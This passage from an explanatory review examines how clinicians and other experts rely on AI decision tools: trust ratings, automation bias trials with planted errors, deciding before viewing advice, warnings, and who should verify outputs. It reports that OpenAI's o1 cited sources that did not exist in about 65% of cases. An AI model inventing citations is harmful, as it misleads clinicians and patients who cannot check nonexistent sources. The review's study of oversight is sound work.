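| Correct final answers | 83 | 83 |
| Agreement with the tool | 92% | 74% |

Both radiologists would have scored 85 by copying the tool. The trusting radiologist over-relies on it and accepts 12 of its 15 errors. The sceptical radiologist catches 12 errors but also rejects 14 right answers. Each gets two fewer cases right than the tool because they reject two more right outputs than wrong ones.

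Their final scores don't show the difference between them. Their agreement rates show that they behave differently, but not how well either is doing. Someone who agreed with this tool on 92 cases could have anywhere from 77 to 93 correct answers, depending on which eight outputs they rejected. The trusting radiologist would probably score higher on a trust questionnaire, but that score wouldn't show that 12 errors got through either. To find that out, a hospital has to keep separate counts of the wrong outputs each person followed and the right outputs they rejected.

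The difference would matter a lot if the tool got worse. Suppose an update left it right in only 60 of 100 cases, and both radiologists kept following its right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before. The trusting radiologist would then get about 64 cases right and the sceptical one about 82.

### What ratings and satisfaction can miss

Jackson and colleagues conclude that clinicians' trust in AI looks roughly appropriate across groups, because experienced clinicians, who have less to gain from a tool, also trust it less. But in individual cases, clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together, so there is little evidence on how one leads to another.

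Ratings can also mislead people about which tool is better. In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested a checklist based on the US intelligence community's standards for its own reports. It scores an AI system on nine criteria, including sourcing, uncertainty and logic. They recruited 177 experts, including 152 airport security officers. The officers decided whether the photo on an identity document showed the same person as a second photo, supposedly taken at the airport.

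Both versions of the software used the same face-matching algorithm. One was designed to do well on the checklist, so it also showed a confidence level for its answer, checked whether the document had expired and offered a page of details. The other gave little more than its answer.

| | Fuller version | Basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist score (from 9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| Average trust rating | 4.62 | 4.18 |
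| Correct decisions | 77% | 75% |
| Average response time | 13.3 seconds | 11.3 seconds |

The officers trusted the fuller version more and took 18% longer with it, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Their higher trust may not have been a mistake, since the fuller version did more for them. Still, an airport that chose software by its trust ratings could be paying for a better display of the same matches.

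The other 25 experts were intelligence analysts, who used a tool that summarised documents. Those with the fuller version gave higher trust ratings and wrote slightly worse reports, but only 23 people finished and neither difference was statistically significant. In both experiments, people who gave a system a high checklist score also tended to trust it. Some of that link may exist only because people who like a system rate it well on every questionnaire. Salehi and colleagues did not test whether anyone's trust matched the software's actual performance.

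Users' satisfaction may be no better a guide to whether a tool can be relied on. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians at an Israeli hospital put 25 real clinical dilemmas to three language models and rated the answers. They then rated answers to 25 more dilemmas without knowing whether a model or a human researcher had written them.

The physicians' satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the models' citations were accurate and relevant. About 65% of the sources cited by OpenAI's o1 did not exist. OpenEvidence, a model made for health care, invented none, but the physicians were no more satisfied with it.

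The study did not measure whether the answers were clinically correct. An answer can be right even if its citation is invented, so the physicians may have judged the medicine well. They also rated the human-written answers as somewhat more reliable and clearer. But a physician can't check an answer against a paper that doesn't exist, and these physicians' ratings did little to reveal the invented citations.

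### Clinicians checking a language model

People can trust a piece of advice less and still accept it. In Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, and they rejected 16% of the right ones.

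So the participants had some sense of which advice was bad, but often did not act on it. The 50% figure may not apply to real clinics. The participants came from an online panel, nobody verified their credentials, and most were nurses judging diagnoses that physicians would usually make. A clinic would also probably soon stop using a tool that was wrong more than half the time.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of the trial of 44 AI-trained physicians that Sánchez describes. Physicians who received ChatGPT's unaltered advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice had planted errors in three of the six cases.

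After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18 percentage points. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 37 points. The advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since both groups could consult ChatGPT, the trial shows how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better alone.

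Junior clinicians may find it especially hard to spot false statements made up by a model. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of those made up by GPT-4o in simulated cases. They did no better when the stakes were higher.

Evidence from real patients is scarcer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model gave advice through the medical records system. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. The model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. But in 118 records, a risk in the clinician's first notes was completely gone from the final version.

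The clinics removed more risks than they added, although these counts don't measure how serious each risk was. The clinicians didn't accept every recommendation, since they left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. Some of the harmful recommendations may have repeated what a clinician had already written.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Users who commit to an answer before seeing the tool's can compare the two. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on trainee teachers in China. They read about classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were plausible but wrong. One treated a quiet student as disengaged, although the student was taking notes and finishing the work.

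Trainees who recorded their own judgement before seeing the advice had 1.9 times the odds of getting both the plan and the reason right when the advice was misleading, compared with trainees who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, their odds were about 0.8 times those of the other group, although that difference could be due to chance.

If the loss on good advice is real, the value of deciding first depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose people who see the advice first are right in 40% of cases when the advice is wrong and in 80% when it is right. Based on Yan's odds ratios, these figures would be about 56% and 77% if people decided first. Deciding first would gain 16 points on wrong advice and lose 3 on right advice, so it would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 17% of the advice were wrong. It would make almost no difference with the two radiologists' tool,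 which is wrong in 15% of cases.

This may help explain why physicians with a good AI have not clearly benefited from deciding first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. The physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% when they saw it first.

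The three-point difference could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review also found better performance when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so the physicians saw little bad advice. Even so, among physicians who answered first, the score for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted the AI and rose in 36%.

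The trial also showed that a language model's second opinion may not be independent. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A model's agreement is weak evidence when the model was given the physician's answer first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should hide that answer until the model has produced its own.

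### Second looks, warnings and training

Deciding first is one cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Others delay the advice or require users to explain why it might be wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which such designs reduced automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically) more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed. They worked especially badly for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

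People also dislike being slowed down. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often frustrating or cumbersome to users. A radiologist who has to type a reason for accepting every flag may soon just type "agree" each time.

A warning that appears only on doubtful outputs would interrupt users less than one on every output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only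 the advice (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light could help with the case test because it changes from one recommendation to the next. But the researchers planted the errors in the trial, so the other models weren't especially likely to make them too. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models may make the same one, and the light would then be green. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure.

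There is less evidence about training, since everyone in the trial of 44 physicians had taken the same course. Choudhury and colleagues gave participants feedback after every case on whether the AI had been right, and participants' trust declined only modestly.

Attempts to improve reliance can also backfire. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, these attempts helped in seven, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. If a warning made the trusting radiologist suspicious of every output, that radiologist could end up like the sceptical one, catching nine more errors but rejecting nine more right answers, and would still score 83.

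### Who should do the checking

Careful checking takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis spent an average of 57 seconds longer per case than those who saw it first. That difference could be chance, but it rose to a statistically significant 92 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial with the same cases, in which access to a language model saved 46 seconds per case, a difference that could also be chance. Deciding first could therefore use up all the time the tool saves. If 200 physicians each consulted a tool five times a day, an extra 57 to 92 seconds per case would add up to 16 to 26 hours a day in total.

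Users have little reason to check an answer if checking is as much work as doing the task themselves. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. Ashoo divides checking a medical answer into three steps: confirming that the sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, that the answer interprets them correctly, and that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. Confirming a source is fairly quick, but completing all three steps repeats much of the work the AI was supposed to save the physician.

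Some of these checks have the same result for every patient, so it is wasteful for each physician to repeat them. Ben Shitrit and colleagues want health systems to provide tools that cite only verified sources and flag uncertain or high-risk recommendations. Clinicians would then check whether a recommendation suits the individual patient. Software could have found most of o1's invented citations before any physician read them. An organisation can also find patterns that individual staff would miss. In Kenya, the reviewers could see harmful recommendations across 16 clinics, while each clinician saw only a small share of them.

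One objection is that an organisation often finds errors too late. The Kenyan reviewers worked from records of patients who had already been seen. Monitoring also mostly produces averages, which help a hospital choose a tool but don't help a physician judge whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Staff may check less carefully if they believe someone else already has, and managers who bought a tool to save money may not look very hard for its mistakes.

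Moving the checks to the hospital could also leave physicians answerable for checks that the hospital failed to do, unless the policy on responsibility changed too. Ashoo quotes a 2024 policy of the US Federation of State Medical Boards under which the physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI.

These are good reasons not to leave all the checking to the organisation, but they don't justify having every physician look up the same citations. The hospital can verify sources, test new versions and measure how often staff follow wrong outputs and reject right ones. The first 100 cases with known answers would be enough to distinguish a radiologist who follows 12 of 15 wrong outputs, like the trusting one, from one who follows 3. Physicians would still have to compare the advice with what they know about the patient, and the hospital would have to schedule time for that.
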